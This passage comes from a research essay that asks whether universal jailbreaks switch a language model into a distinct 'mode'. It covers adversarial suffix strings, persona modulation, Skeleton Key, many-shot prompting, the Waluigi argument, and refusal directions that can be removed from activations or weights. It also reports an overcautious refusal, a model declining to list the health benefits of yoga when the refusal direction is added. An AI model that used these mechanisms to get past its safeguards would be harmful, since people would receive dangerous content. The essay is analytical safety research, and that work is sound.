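where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the agreeing phrase after reading the request and the string. A term is large if the model is unlikely to agree and close to zero if it is almost certain to. Because the same $s$ appears in every term, a string that wins agreement to only one request scores badly. The search repeatedly replaces tokens in the string and keeps the replacements that lower the total. It needs access to a model's weights, so the team ran it on small open models and then tried the results on commercial ones.

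The word "mode" had already appeared in the text of jailbreaks, and Zou and colleagues used it to explain how they work. Their introduction says that targeting the start of the reply "switches the model into a kind of 'mode'" in which the objectionable content follows at once. Their method section describes the intuition as putting the model into a "state" in which agreement is the most likely response. Both words are in quotation marks in the original. They did not examine activations or ask a later question without the string, so the paper does not show that the "mode" lasts beyond one reply.

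The researchers measured universality by building a string using 25 harmful requests and testing it on 100 others. On Vicuna-7B, a small open model, it succeeded on 98% of the new requests, and a string built for Meta's Llama 2 succeeded on 84%. A string that suited only the original 25 requests would not have succeeded this often.

The strings did transfer to commercial models, but those results are easier to misread because the headline figures count a request as a success if *any* of several strings worked. They measure how many requests the whole collection covers, not how universal a single string is. Across 388 requests, the collection succeeded on 86.6% with GPT-3.5 and 46.9% with GPT-4, while the best single short string succeeded on 47.4% with GPT-3.5 and 34.5% with GPT-4. (The paper's text gives somewhat higher figures for the collection than its table of results.) With Claude 2,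 the whole collection succeeded on only 2.1%, although the same strings had done well on an earlier Claude model.

Zou and colleagues also reported that GPT-3.5 could still refuse extreme requests when the string was present. One of them spent up to 30 seconds rewording each failed request, often by swapping one ordinary phrase for another, and got the model to comply with nearly all of them. So the string made compliance more likely, but the model's response still depended on the request. That fits a shift in probabilities at least as well as a switch between modes, though a mode could also be partial.

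### Personas and the "unrestricted chat mode"

Later in 2023, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues returned to role play and automated it in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*. For each harmful request, a language model chose characters likely to go along with it and wrote text casting the target model in those roles. The team contrasted their approach with attacks limited to "a single prompt-answer pair", citing Zou and colleagues as an example. They wrote that persona modulation lets an attacker enter an "unrestricted chat mode" and work with the model on tasks that take several steps.

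This claim is about a condition that lasts beyond one reply, but the main experiment measured only individual replies. For each of 43 categories of harm, GPT-4 wrote one request, five characters and three casting prompts per character. The team ran each prompt three times, for 1,935 replies per model, and another copy of GPT-4 judged whether each reply was harmful.

| Model | Harmful replies without a persona | Harmful replies with a persona |
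|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% |

The rise is large, and the true rates with a persona were probably even higher, because the judge missed about a third of the replies that people had labelled harmful. But the judge scored only the first reply after each request, so the experiment did not test whether the model would have stayed in character for a second request, or complied with one on a different subject.

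Shah and colleagues tailored the characters to each category of request instead of testing one fixed prompt across many requests. They used an aggressive propagandist for disinformation and a disreputable industrialist for child labour. Even so, the success rate on GPT-4 ranged from 100% for promoting cults to 2.2% for advocating genocide and zero for publishing people's private details. Their method was general, but it produced a new jailbreak for each kind of request, so it doesn't meet the definition of a universal jailbreak. On GPT-4 and Vicuna, they also put the text assigning the character in the system prompt, which someone using only a chat window normally cannot edit.

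Many of the requests looked harmless. The one for sexism was to describe the roles of men and women in society. For genocide, GPT-4 wrote a question about methods of population control, which Shah and colleagues acknowledged was not strictly on the subject. An ordinary chat model would probably answer such questions inoffensively rather than refuse them, so the jump from 0.23% to 42.48% must partly reflect a change in what the model wrote, not only a drop in refusals. This fits the idea of a mode better than a single defeated refusal would, because the character changed answers that the model was willing to give anyway.

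The evidence for the "unrestricted chat mode" is a set of demonstrations. A person adjusted the automatically written prompts, cast GPT-4 in a role, and talked with it, obtaining instructions for making drugs and laundering money, among other things. Shah and colleagues reported that this combined approach worked for almost all their requests and took 10 to 30 minutes each time. They gave no success rate by turn, and because a skilled person steered the conversation, it is hard to tell how much the persona contributed.

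### Skeleton Key

Microsoft made the most explicit claim about a mode in an announcement on 26 June 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft details threat from new AI jailbreaking method*. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* describes a multi-turn attack in which the user asks the model to change its rules so that it attaches a warning to harmful material instead of refusing to produce it. If the attack succeeds, the model acknowledges the new rule and then complies with later requests, however harmful.

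According to Microsoft, Skeleton Key puts models "in a mode where a user can directly request tasks". The company contrasted it with Crescendo, an attack in which the user has to approach the forbidden subject indirectly. A user who relies on disguise has to disguise each new request, which is supposedly unnecessary once Skeleton Key has worked.

Microsoft tested the attack in April and May 2024. It reported success on seven models: Meta's Llama 3 70B, Google's Gemini Pro, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and Cohere's Command R+. The requests covered explosives, bioweapons, political content, self-harm, racism, drugs, graphic sex and violence. Microsoft wrote that all seven complied "fully and without censorship", apart from the warning.

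If that is accurate, Skeleton Key worked across requests, domains and models, which are three of the ways a jailbreak can be universal. Microsoft's announcement gives no count of requests or attempts, no success rate for any model, no rate for the same requests without the attack, and no account of how anyone judged the replies. It also leaves out how many later requests the testers made in one conversation, whether compliance weakened as the conversation went on, and whether they asked about unrelated subjects in the same chat or started a new one for each. These omissions are understandable in a security notice meant to warn customers, and this one also recommends Microsoft's own filters, but they leave the claim of a lasting mode without published support.

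Microsoft wrote that once a model ignores its guardrails, it cannot tell malicious requests from any others, but the company's own description of the attack makes this doubtful. The new rule required a warning when the material was harmful, and the models supplied one. A model that attaches warnings to dangerous answers and not to harmless ones is still telling them apart, even though it now answers both. Microsoft described no harmless requests in its tests, so the models may have attached warnings to everything, but nothing in the announcement suggests that they did.

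GPT-4 resisted Skeleton Key when the request to change the rules came in a user message, but not when it came in a system message written by the tester. Microsoft concluded that GPT-4's separation of the two kinds of message limited attackers' ability to override its behaviour. The attack's success thus depended on how much authority the model gave to an instruction. Competing objectives would predict this, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* classifies one tactic in Microsoft's example, claiming that a request is for education or research, as a case of competing objectives. A persistent instruction might explain everything Microsoft reported, because the accepted rule stays in the context while the user makes further requests.

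### The same methods on current models

The success rates for these methods come from models released between 2022 and early 2024, so they are not estimates for today's systems. Developers have also had time to respond. Zou and colleagues and Microsoft both shared their findings with affected companies before publishing, and Microsoft changed its own products, including its Copilot assistants. Developers can also read the prompts that users posted on public forums and train models to refuse them. The collapse in success rates on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 shows how quickly a published prompt can stop working.

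It is less clear whether the underlying tactics have stopped working. FAR.AI's techniques included personas, and many of its attacks still worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But FAR.AI tested techniques in combination, so its counts can't be attributed to role play or any other single technique. A persona that no longer works alone could still be useful in combination with other techniques.

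## What it would mean for a model to switch modes

Zou and colleagues, Shah and colleagues, and Microsoft all described their attacks as putting a model into a mode, but none explained how a model in a mode would differ from one that had simply failed to refuse. Almost any successful attack could therefore seem to confirm their description. The mode claim is that some universal jailbreaks work by moving the model into a distinct mode. It is only worth testing if a jailbreak could fail to meet its conditions.

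### Four conditions

A mode changes replies to many unrelated requests, so its effects should have generality. Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to explain how to break into a computer. If the model has switched modes, it should also be more willing to answer a plainly worded question about forging banknotes. The plain wording is essential, because a universality score comes from applying the method afresh to every request. Let $J$ be a conversation that contains a successful jailbreak, $H$ a harmless conversation of the same length, and $r$ a plain request from a domain that the jailbreak didn't touch. The quantity to measure is

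$$P(\text{comply} \mid J, r) - P(\text{comply} \mid H, r)$$

averaged over many such requests. The comparison with $H$ is needed because a long context might weaken refusals by itself.

A switch of mode should also change behaviour unrelated to refusing, such as the model's tone, the opinions it professes, or its answers to harmless questions. If a model stopped refusing but stayed the same in every other respect, it would be odd to call that a different mode.

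Persistence means that the model continues to treat later requests in the same conversation differently, without anyone repeating the attack. This can be too easy to satisfy, because a rule the model has accepted, like Skeleton Key's, stays in the context. A stricter test would delete the attack's wording and keep only what the model wrote in response.

The word "switch" also implies that there are few states between one mode and the other. An average success rate can't show whether this is true. Suppose a jailbreak raises compliance to 50%, and a tester makes the same two unrelated requests in each of many conversations. If the model is always in an intermediate state, with an independent 50% chance of complying with each request, it will answer both in 25% of the conversations. If it has switched completely in half of the conversations and not at all in the rest, it will answer both in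 50% of them and neither in the other 50%. The success rate per request is the same in both cases, so the tester has to check whether a model that complies with one request is more likely to comply with the other in the same conversation.

### Three rival explanations

A jailbreak may defeat each refusal separately. For example, disguising the subject could work on one request after another, but the model would still refuse the next undisguised request.

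A universal jailbreak may weaken a single tendency to refuse instead of switching the model's mode. Suppose a model refuses any request that seems more harmful than some cut-off, and the jailbreak raises the cut-off. The model would then answer many unrelated requests, mild ones before extreme ones, but its tone and opinions would stay the same. As this explanation predicts, GPT-3.5 still refused the most extreme requests when Zou and colleagues' strings were added.

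Alternatively, the model may just continue an answer once it has begun. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain Zou and colleagues' strings this way in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from Anthropic, even though they favour a theory based on characters. They doubt that a gibberish string makes a helpful assistant seem more likely to comply. They think the string exploits a fault in the model that makes it begin its reply agreeably, and the model then continues from that opening. This kind of effect should last only until the end of the reply.

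| Explanation | Unrelated plain requests | Behaviour other than refusing | Later requests, attack not repeated | Intermediate conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch of mode | Affected | Shifts too | Affected | Few |
| Refusals defeated separately | Unaffected | Unchanged | Unaffected | No prediction |
| One weakened tendency to refuse | Affected, mild ones most | Unchanged | Affected while the cause stays in the context | Many |
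| Answer continued once begun | Unaffected | Unchanged | Unaffected | Few, within one reply |

A mode switch and a weaker tendency to refuse both predict generality, so only joint change and discreteness can distinguish them. Most jailbreak experiments have measured neither. Both explanations can also apply to the same jailbreak. An agreeable opening might weaken refusal enough to produce one harmful answer, and that answer, once in the context, might lead the model to treat the conversation as one where such questions get answered.

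### Trying the definition on four cases

Encoded requests, like those Wei and colleagues sent to GPT-4, are the clearest example of a jailbreak that doesn't count as a mode switch. The encoding could work in every domain, and so be universal, but it gives the model no reason to treat a later question in plain English differently. If the model did treat it differently, the harmful answer already in the context would be a more likely cause than the encoding.

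A story with a villain is harder to classify, because the villain's views, manner and willingness to explain a crime appear together, which looks like joint change, but the same model writes the detective's lines a paragraph later. The useful test is to ask the model a plain question outside the story. If it refuses, the villain was confined to his own lines, and writing such lines is an ordinary skill in a text predictor. If it answers as the villain would, the character has spread to the model's own replies. The distinction is less clear when the model plays the villain for the whole conversation, because there is no narrator outside the role.

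The effect of a long run of examples depends on which subjects they cover. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled the context with invented exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions, then asked a harmful question of their own. They tested whether Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, would answer when the examples and the final question were about different subjects. The attack failed on a question about deception when all the examples concerned discrimination, but when the examples came from every category except deception, it worked as well as it did with examples about deception. The same pattern held for most of the categories they tried.

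This result is hard to explain by a single weakened tendency to refuse, because a long run of harmful answers about discrimination should have lowered that tendency for deception too. It makes more sense if the model infers what kind of assistant it is reading about. Bigoted answers fit an assistant who is bigoted but otherwise careful, while harmful answers on a dozen subjects fit one who will answer anything. The diverse examples therefore meet the condition of generality, but the experiment did not settle the question of joint change.

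An ordinary system prompt can pass nearly all the tests. Suppose a developer tells a model to reply as a gruff old sailor. The instruction affects answers about both tax and poetry, changes vocabulary, humour and length together, and lasts through the conversation without being repeated. Only discreteness is debatable, because a voice can be more or less gruff. Developers commonly set up modes in this sense on purpose. It is still uncertain whether a jailbreak can set up a mode in which the refusals disappear along with the usual manner.

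### Replies as a mixture of characters

Most talk of modes rests on a theory older than ChatGPT. A writer using the name janus set it out in September 2022 in an essay called *Simulators*. According to Scott Alexander's plain-language account, *Janus Simulators*, earlier writers on AI safety had imagined AI as an agent pursuing a goal, a genie carrying out orders, or an oracle answering questions. Janus instead likened a language model to a simulator, a system that can generate any number of characters without being one of them.

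Shanahan and colleagues (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, put the idea in terms of probability. In their account, a chat model doesn't settle on one character when a conversation starts. It maintains a "superposition", which despite the name from physics is just a probability distribution over all the characters consistent with the text so far, and it refines this distribution as the dialogue proceeds. For a context $x$, a reply $y$ and possible characters $c$,

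$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(y \mid c, x)$$

The first factor is the probability of each character given the context, and the second is how likely that character is to give the reply. If the model updates by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on evidence, then

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{P(c)\,P(x \mid c)}{\sum_{c'} P(c')\,P(x \mid c')}$$

where $P(c)$ is the prior, the character's probability before the conversation begins. A jailbreak, on this theory, is text that an unrestricted character's conversation would be much likelier to contain than an ordinary assistant's.

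Each of the four conditions corresponds to something in the formula. The effect is general if the same few characters govern the replies to many kinds of request. Traits change jointly if the characters differ in many traits, and the change persists if later text is rarely evidence against the current character. The change is discrete only if one character at a time holds nearly all the probability.

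The formula alone does not establish any of this, because any probability distribution can be written as a mixture, usually in infinitely many ways. For example, a mixture of two characters who differ only in how often they refuse would make exactly the same predictions as the theory that the model's tendency to refuse has weakened. Nardo, who wrote the best-known argument about characters turning bad, conceded that this freedom threatens to make the theory "ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial". A mixture explains a model's behavior only if there are few characters and they stay recognizable from one request to the next.

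Marks and colleagues propose that a model learns in pretraining to simulate real people, fictional characters and machines, and that later training refines its idea of one character, the Assistant. The Assistant's traits, they suggest, then largely determine the model's replies. In a strict version of the theory, each training example acts as evidence about who the Assistant is, just as a message in a conversation does. They consider that version somewhat too strong.

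Their best evidence that traits change together comes from training. Models trained to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests later expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This didn't happen when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that writing flawed code on request is merely obedient, but writing it unasked suggests malice, and the model generalizes to the sort of character who would do it. These experiments make it plausible that traits change together, but because they altered the weights, they don't establish that a jailbreak can change all the traits at once.

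Other findings in the same essay count against a simple link between refusing and the Assistant. The team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document about a biological weapon, with no chat formatting and no assistant, and the model always changed the subject. If refusal belonged only to the Assistant character, the model should have continued the document. One explanation they consider is that the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes. They also note that the few internal features found only in models that have had this later training often concern refusal. A jailbreak that replaced the Assistant with another character might therefore leave much of the refusing in place. The theory needs evidence about whether jailbroken models resemble other characters internally, which researchers have since measured.

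### How gradual updating can look like a switch

Suppose the prior odds of an unrestricted character are 1 to 9,999, and each exchange in a conversation is ten times as likely with that character as with the ordinary assistant. Each exchange then multiplies the odds by 10.

| Consistent exchanges | Odds of the unrestricted character | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 10 to 9,999 | 0.1% |
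| 2 | 100 to 9,999 | 1% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 9,999 | 9% |
| 4 | 10,000 to 9,999 | 50% |
| 5 | 100,000 to 9,999 | 91% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 to 9,999 | 99% |

Each exchange multiplies the odds by the same factor, so they rise in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The probability follows an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, because it can't go below zero or above one. A user would therefore notice almost nothing for three exchanges and then see the model's behaviour switch within the next two. This makes a sudden change in replies poor evidence of a sudden change in whatever produces them.

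A single conversation may still switch abruptly. When the unrestricted character has a probability of 9%, the model will occasionally write a reply in that character's manner, and the reply becomes further evidence in the context. If the ordinary assistant would have written that reply once in a thousand times and the unrestricted character always would, the reply multiplies the odds of the unrestricted character by 1,000. Conversations where this happens early would switch early, and others might never switch, while the average over many conversations would rise smoothly.

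Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a general result about mixtures of this kind. They divided a model's output into a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one with prior probability $w$. If each sentence typical of the ill-behaved component adds at least $\beta$ to the logarithm of its odds, on average, then some prompt of

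$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{w} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences brings the whole model's behaviour to within $\epsilon$ of the ill-behaved component's. The length depends on the logarithm of $1/w$, so rarity gives little protection. In the example above, the character reaches even odds after four exchanges, and making it ten thousand times rarer would only delay that to eight.

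Wolf and colleagues' theorem makes the strong assumption that the ill-behaved component behaves badly, on average, after every possible prompt. This comes close to assuming a mode, at least for one kind of behaviour, and then proving that a user can reach it. The proof shows that a suitable prompt exists under these conditions, but it is not evidence that known jailbreaks work this way.

The researchers tested the idea on the chat version of Llama 2 13B. Nobody can extract a component from a model, so they used a copy of the model trained to be disagreeable as a stand-in. As they fed the original model more sentences written by the copy, its replies became more like the copy's. The change took roughly three sentences, as their estimates had predicted. The replies they sampled along the way fell into two types: some were disagreeable, and in others the model tried to avoid being disagreeable.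 This is slight evidence that the modes are discrete, though the experiment involved no harmful requests.

Real models don't update by a constant factor. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a formula to three open models, chiefly the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They asked each model whether it would say various statements, some typical of a psychopath, a narcissist or a nihilist. Before the question they placed up to 128 examples of an assistant answering as that person would. For $N$ examples, the log odds that the model would answer in character were

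$$\log \text{odds} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ reflects the prior, $\gamma$ the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ how quickly further examples lose their value. The two characters are equally likely when

$$N^{*} = \left(-\frac{b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If each exchange adds less evidence than the last, the shift in the worked example takes more exchanges. For example, if the evidence grew with the square root of the number of exchanges (an exponent chosen only for illustration), the unrestricted character would reach 9% after 9 exchanges, 50% after 16 and 91% after 25. The curve would keep the same general shape, but the change would be so gradual that few users would call it a switch.

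The formula fits extremely well, with a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and actual probabilities on data left out of the fitting. As a second intervention, Bigelow and colleagues pushed the models' activations along a direction, a line in the space of activations along which a property such as psychopathy varies. This shifted the curve as a different prior would. The left-out data came from certain strengths of this push. So the correlation measures how well the formula predicts new strengths of the push for a character it has already been fitted to, which is easier than predicting a new character.

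The results support the sigmoid more than the modes. Every question in a test concerned the same character, so the experiment didn't measure the kind of generality the mode claim requires. The researchers fitted averages over many contexts, and averages can't distinguish a model that is halfway switched in every context from one that has fully switched in half of them. They also got similar curves from a task with no character, in which the model had to learn swapped labels for good and bad financial news. These models evidently produce a sigmoid when they learn a pattern from examples, whether or not the pattern is a personality.

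Anil and colleagues had come to a similar view of their long runs of harmful examples. On Claude 2.0 the attack never worked with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. They measured how unlikely the harmful answer remained after $n$ examples and found that, on average,

$$-\log P(\text{harmful answer}) = C\,n^{-s} + K$$

This relationship is a power law. $C$ sets how unlikely the answer is at first, $s$ sets how fast examples raise its probability, and $K$ sets a floor. Models' improvement on harmless tasks, such as quizzes and logic problems, followed the same form, so the researchers suggested that the attack uses the ordinary mechanism by which models learn from examples.

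In the worked example, once the unrestricted character dominates, each further exchange cuts $-\log P$ about tenfold. Under a power law with $K$ at zero, each tenfold cut requires multiplying the number of examples by the same factor again, so $-\log P$ falls more and more slowly as examples are added. This suggests a gradual change, but Anil and colleagues averaged over many requests, and the average could be smooth even if each request switched abruptly, as long as they switched at different numbers of examples.

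Both general safety training and training aimed at this attack raised $C$ but left the slope $s$ roughly unchanged. In mixture terms, training made the harmful character rarer but did not reduce how much each example shifted the model toward it. If $s$ were 0.5, doubling $C$ would quadruple the number of examples an attacker needs, which is a real obstacle when a model can read only a limited amount of text. These findings come from 2023 models, and the researchers acknowledged that a qualitatively different kind of training might change the slope.

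### The Waluigi argument

The mixture theory does not predict which way a conversation will drift. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a LessWrong post, Nardo (2023) argued that it drifts towards bad characters and stays there. The effect is named after Waluigi, the spiteful counterpart of Nintendo's amiable character Luigi.

Nardo assumes that a chat model is a mixture of characters, and that everything in the context changes their weights. He argues that describing a well-behaved character also makes its opposite easier to produce. Fiction is full of loyal servants who turn out to be traitors, so a list of rules that an assistant always obeys is also a plausible opening for a story about an assistant who breaks them. He concludes that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to elicit the exact opposite.

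Nardo also argued that a polite reply is only weak evidence against a rule-breaking character, which can feign good behaviour, while a single hostile reply rules out a good character, which doesn't misbehave. The model can therefore move from the good character to the bad one but not back, and he inferred that a long enough conversation would eventually end with the bad one. As evidence he pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in early 2023 turned from polite to hostile in published conversations and, in those he cited, did not turn back.

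Commenters found a mistake in the inference. Suppose the good character always replies "A", the bad one replies "A" or "B" with equal chance, and the two start out equally likely. Each "A" is weak evidence for the good character, but the evidence adds up. The odds in its favour double with each "A", so after ten the bad character's probability is 1 in 1,025. Before the first reply, the chance of ever seeing a "B" is 50%, the prior probability of the bad character.

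Another commenter partly defended the conclusion. A model can read only a limited amount of text, and if this one sees just the last ten replies, the bad character's probability can never fall below 1 in 1,025. A "B" will then eventually appear, and if the bad character always replies "B" after that, the model will too. This matters little in practice in this example, because at the minimum probability each reply has a 1 in 2,050 chance of being "B", so the average wait would be about 2,050 replies. Nardo accepted the correction, agreed that the context limit shifts the odds towards bad characters, and wrote that the transitions "aren't inevitable".

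The premise that good characters never misbehave is also doubtful. Many fictional heroes pose as villains, and a user could supply a story in which the assistant's hostility had been an act. Nardo replied that such double agents probably have little weight in the mixture, and that they would still hand over forbidden information while playing the part. That matters to a developer worried about harm, but a double agent can also return to good behavior, which undercuts the claim that the mode switch only goes one way.

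A refusal creates a more serious difficulty. Suppose the ordinary assistant refuses a certain request 99% of the time and the unrestricted character refuses it 1% of the time. A single refusal divides the unrestricted character's odds by 99. In the worked example, this would lower its probability from 50% back to 1%, undoing about two exchanges of progress. If the unrestricted character never refuses, one refusal reduces its probability to zero, and later compliance cannot restore it. Wolf and colleagues included this effect in a theorem about conversations. A model's well-behaved replies count as evidence for its well-behaved component, so the user needs extra text to outweigh them, in proportion to how much the model has written.

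A defender of Nardo's argument can answer that the bad character was only pretending to refuse. One commenter reported that ChatGPT gave him a single forbidden answer and then returned to normal behaviour, in a test he admitted wasn't rigorous. Someone asked in reply why the refusal shouldn't be attributed to a deceptive bad character. If both compliance and refusal are consistent with the bad character, no response from the model can show that it has left the mode, and the condition of persistence can't fail. To make the argument testable, its defender has to specify in advance how often a pretending character would refuse, and what else in its replies would reveal the pretence.

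Anil and colleagues tested two defences against prompts filled with harmful examples. With 205 such examples in the context, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to 61% of requests about deception. Adding examples of refusals at the start reduced this only to 54%, so the refusals didn't eliminate the effect of the later examples. Because the context now included refusals, a character who never refuses can't explain this result, though one who has recently been complying can. The second defence, a few sentences of warning placed before and after the prompt, cut the rate from 61% to 2%. That is hard to reconcile with a state that the model enters easily and can't leave.

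The claim that training for a property makes its opposite easier to elicit has mixed support. *Waluigi Effect*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, treats most chatbot jailbreaks, including DAN, as instances of this effect. That claims too much, since Wei and colleagues could explain DAN by competing objectives alone. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, a LessWrong post, argues that training for a simple property already common in the data should not make the opposite easier to elicit. By contrast, Wolf and colleagues estimated that the ill-behaved component was about five times as distinguishable, per sentence, in the trained Llama 2 model as in its base model. Training might therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier to elicit with a short prompt. Wolf and colleagues tested only two behaviours, used stand-ins for the components, and left the idea as a conjecture.

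The one-way drift also depends on a model's training data. Nardo based his asymmetry on stories, in which unmasked traitors seldom become loyal again. One commenter pointed out that developers can train on conversations in which an assistant slips and then corrects itself, and a model trained on enough of these would predict recovery as a normal continuation. Marks and colleagues add that text about earlier chatbots now enters the pretraining data and appears to shape the characters that newer models take on. The training data for a 2026 model contains far more text about assistants and jailbreaks than the data for the models Nardo was writing about.

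## Whether jailbreaks share one mechanism inside the model

Jailbreaks that use role-play, an encoded question or a string of gibberish look very different. If they all changed the same thing inside a model, that could explain why one method works on many unrelated requests. It would not show that the model had switched modes, because they might change only its tendency to refuse.

### Finding and testing a direction

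Researchers who want to find a property such as refusal in a model's activations usually start with two sets of prompts, for example harmful requests and harmless ones. They run the model on both and record its activations at one layer and one token, often a token just before the reply begins. Each prompt gives a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The direction runs from the average of one set to the average of the other. If $h(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$, $A$ the harmful set and $B$ the harmless one, then

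$$r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

Dividing $r$ by its length gives $\hat r$, which has length one. The dot product $\hat r \cdot h$ then measures how strongly any activation $h$ expresses the direction.

A difference between averages doesn't show that the model uses it for anything, since harmful requests may also differ from harmless ones in length or vocabulary. So researchers intervene while the model is running. They remove the direction with

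$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$$

or add it, at a chosen strength $\alpha$, with

$$h' = h + \alpha r$$

If removing the direction stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, the direction influences refusal rather than just correlating with it.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were $(5, 6)$ for harmful requests and $(2, 2)$ for harmless ones. The difference between them is $r = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$. A harmful request with activation $(4, 7)$ has a strength of $0.6 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 7 = 8$ along this direction. Removing the direction gives $(4, 7) - 8 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (-0.8, 0.6)$, which has a strength of zero but keeps whatever the activation encodes at right angles to $r$. For a harmless request with activation $(3, 1)$, adding $r$ gives $(6, 5)$ and raises the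 strength from 2.6 to 7.6, close to the harmful average of 7.8.

### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a candidate direction at every layer for each token that the chat format places after the user's request. They kept the candidate whose removal reduced refusals most, considering only candidates that caused refusals when added and barely changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts when removed.

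They then tried 100 new harmful requests. On the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, removing the direction cut the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate classifier judged safe from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction had the opposite effect. With it added, Gemma 7B, a Google model, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the poses could be dangerous.

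Removing a direction is the clearest available example of weakening a model's tendency to refuse. The same change, applied to every request, made models answer many unrelated harmful questions, which is the generality that the mode claim was supposed to explain. But removing a direction requires access to the model's weights or activations, so it isn't a jailbreak in the sense of a specially designed input.

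The researchers also made the removal permanent by editing the weights, and little else about the models seemed to change. The edited Llama 3 70B scored within half a percentage point of the original on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The edited Llama 3 8B's replies to a sample of harmless requests were practically indistinguishable from the original's, and often identical. When asked which of five requests it would refuse, it named the same three as the original, though its reasons made little sense. A model that had taken on an unrestricted character would presumably have described itself differently.

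This result is partly due to Arditi and colleagues' selection rule, which discarded candidate directions that disturbed harmless replies. Other directions may change refusal and character together. But a single direction that affects refusal and little else is enough to show that a jailbreak can be general without giving the model a new character. The one consistent side effect was a drop of a few points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The researchers point out that its questions on conspiracies and stereotypes are close to subjects that models refuse.

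Another of the paper's results fits less well with the title's claim of a single direction. On a set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% without a system prompt but only 22.6% with its default one, which contains safety guidelines. The 70B version complied with 62.9% and 4.4%, respectively. Something other than the removed direction was evidently still preventing harmful answers. Alibaba's Qwen models complied about equally often with and without a system prompt, and further analysis suggested that the wording of the prompts didn't fully explain the difference between the two model families.

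To test whether a real jailbreak acts on the same direction, the researchers took a gibberish string of the kind Zou and colleagues had found and added it to 128 harmful requests to Qwen 1.8B. The string lowered the direction's strength to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The researchers traced this to attention, the operation by which a model draws on earlier tokens when processing the current one. The eight components that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the harmful request, but they drew on the string instead when it was present. This looks like a weakened tendency to refuse, and nothing suggests that the model took on a different character, but the result comes from one string and one very small model.

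### Several directions with a similar effect

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues challenged the idea that refusal depends on a single direction in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025). They searched for directions by gradient descent, the method of gradual adjustment also used to train the models, instead of subtracting averages. They looked for directions that produced refusals when added, and that produced harmful answers but left harmless replies unchanged when removed.

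It found whole families of such directions. For a set of basis directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ at right angles to one another, every mixture

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

with at least one weight above zero also controlled refusal. Geometrically, such mixtures form a cone. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, although in the smaller models many of the directions in the larger cones worked poorly.

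The five directions may not be five separate mechanisms, because removing one direction at an early layer weakened another at later layers, even when the two were at right angles. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore added a stricter requirement that removing either direction leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several directions met it and still controlled refusal, though each new one was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of them together worked better than removing any one, and removing four or more worked better than removing the standard direction, which is found from averages. This is good evidence that the directions have partly separate functions. The researchers also built input strings that suppressed one of these directions and got past the model's refusals 36% of the time, which shows that text alone can affect that direction.

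The search trained every direction on the same target replies, which it had generated by removing or adding the standard direction. The researchers acknowledge that this may have kept it from finding mechanisms that work very differently.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) helps to reconcile the two views. It computes a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unsafe, too vague or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differ, and those for safety and content policy are closer to one another than to the rest. But pushing the activations along any of them gives much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of features shared by all the kinds, plus other features that shape the style of each refusal. What the directions control matters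 more for the mode claim than how many there are, and in all this work they control whether and how a model refuses.

### Recognizing harm and refusing

A direction found by comparing harmful with harmless requests may represent harm rather than refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged this, and one of their findings suggests it. In four base models, which had never learned to refuse, the direction was already strong on harmful requests and weak on harmless ones. Later training apparently connected this existing representation of harm to refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same formulas on newer Qwen and Llama models but compares prompts that the model refused with prompts that it didn't, a contrast more closely tied to refusal.

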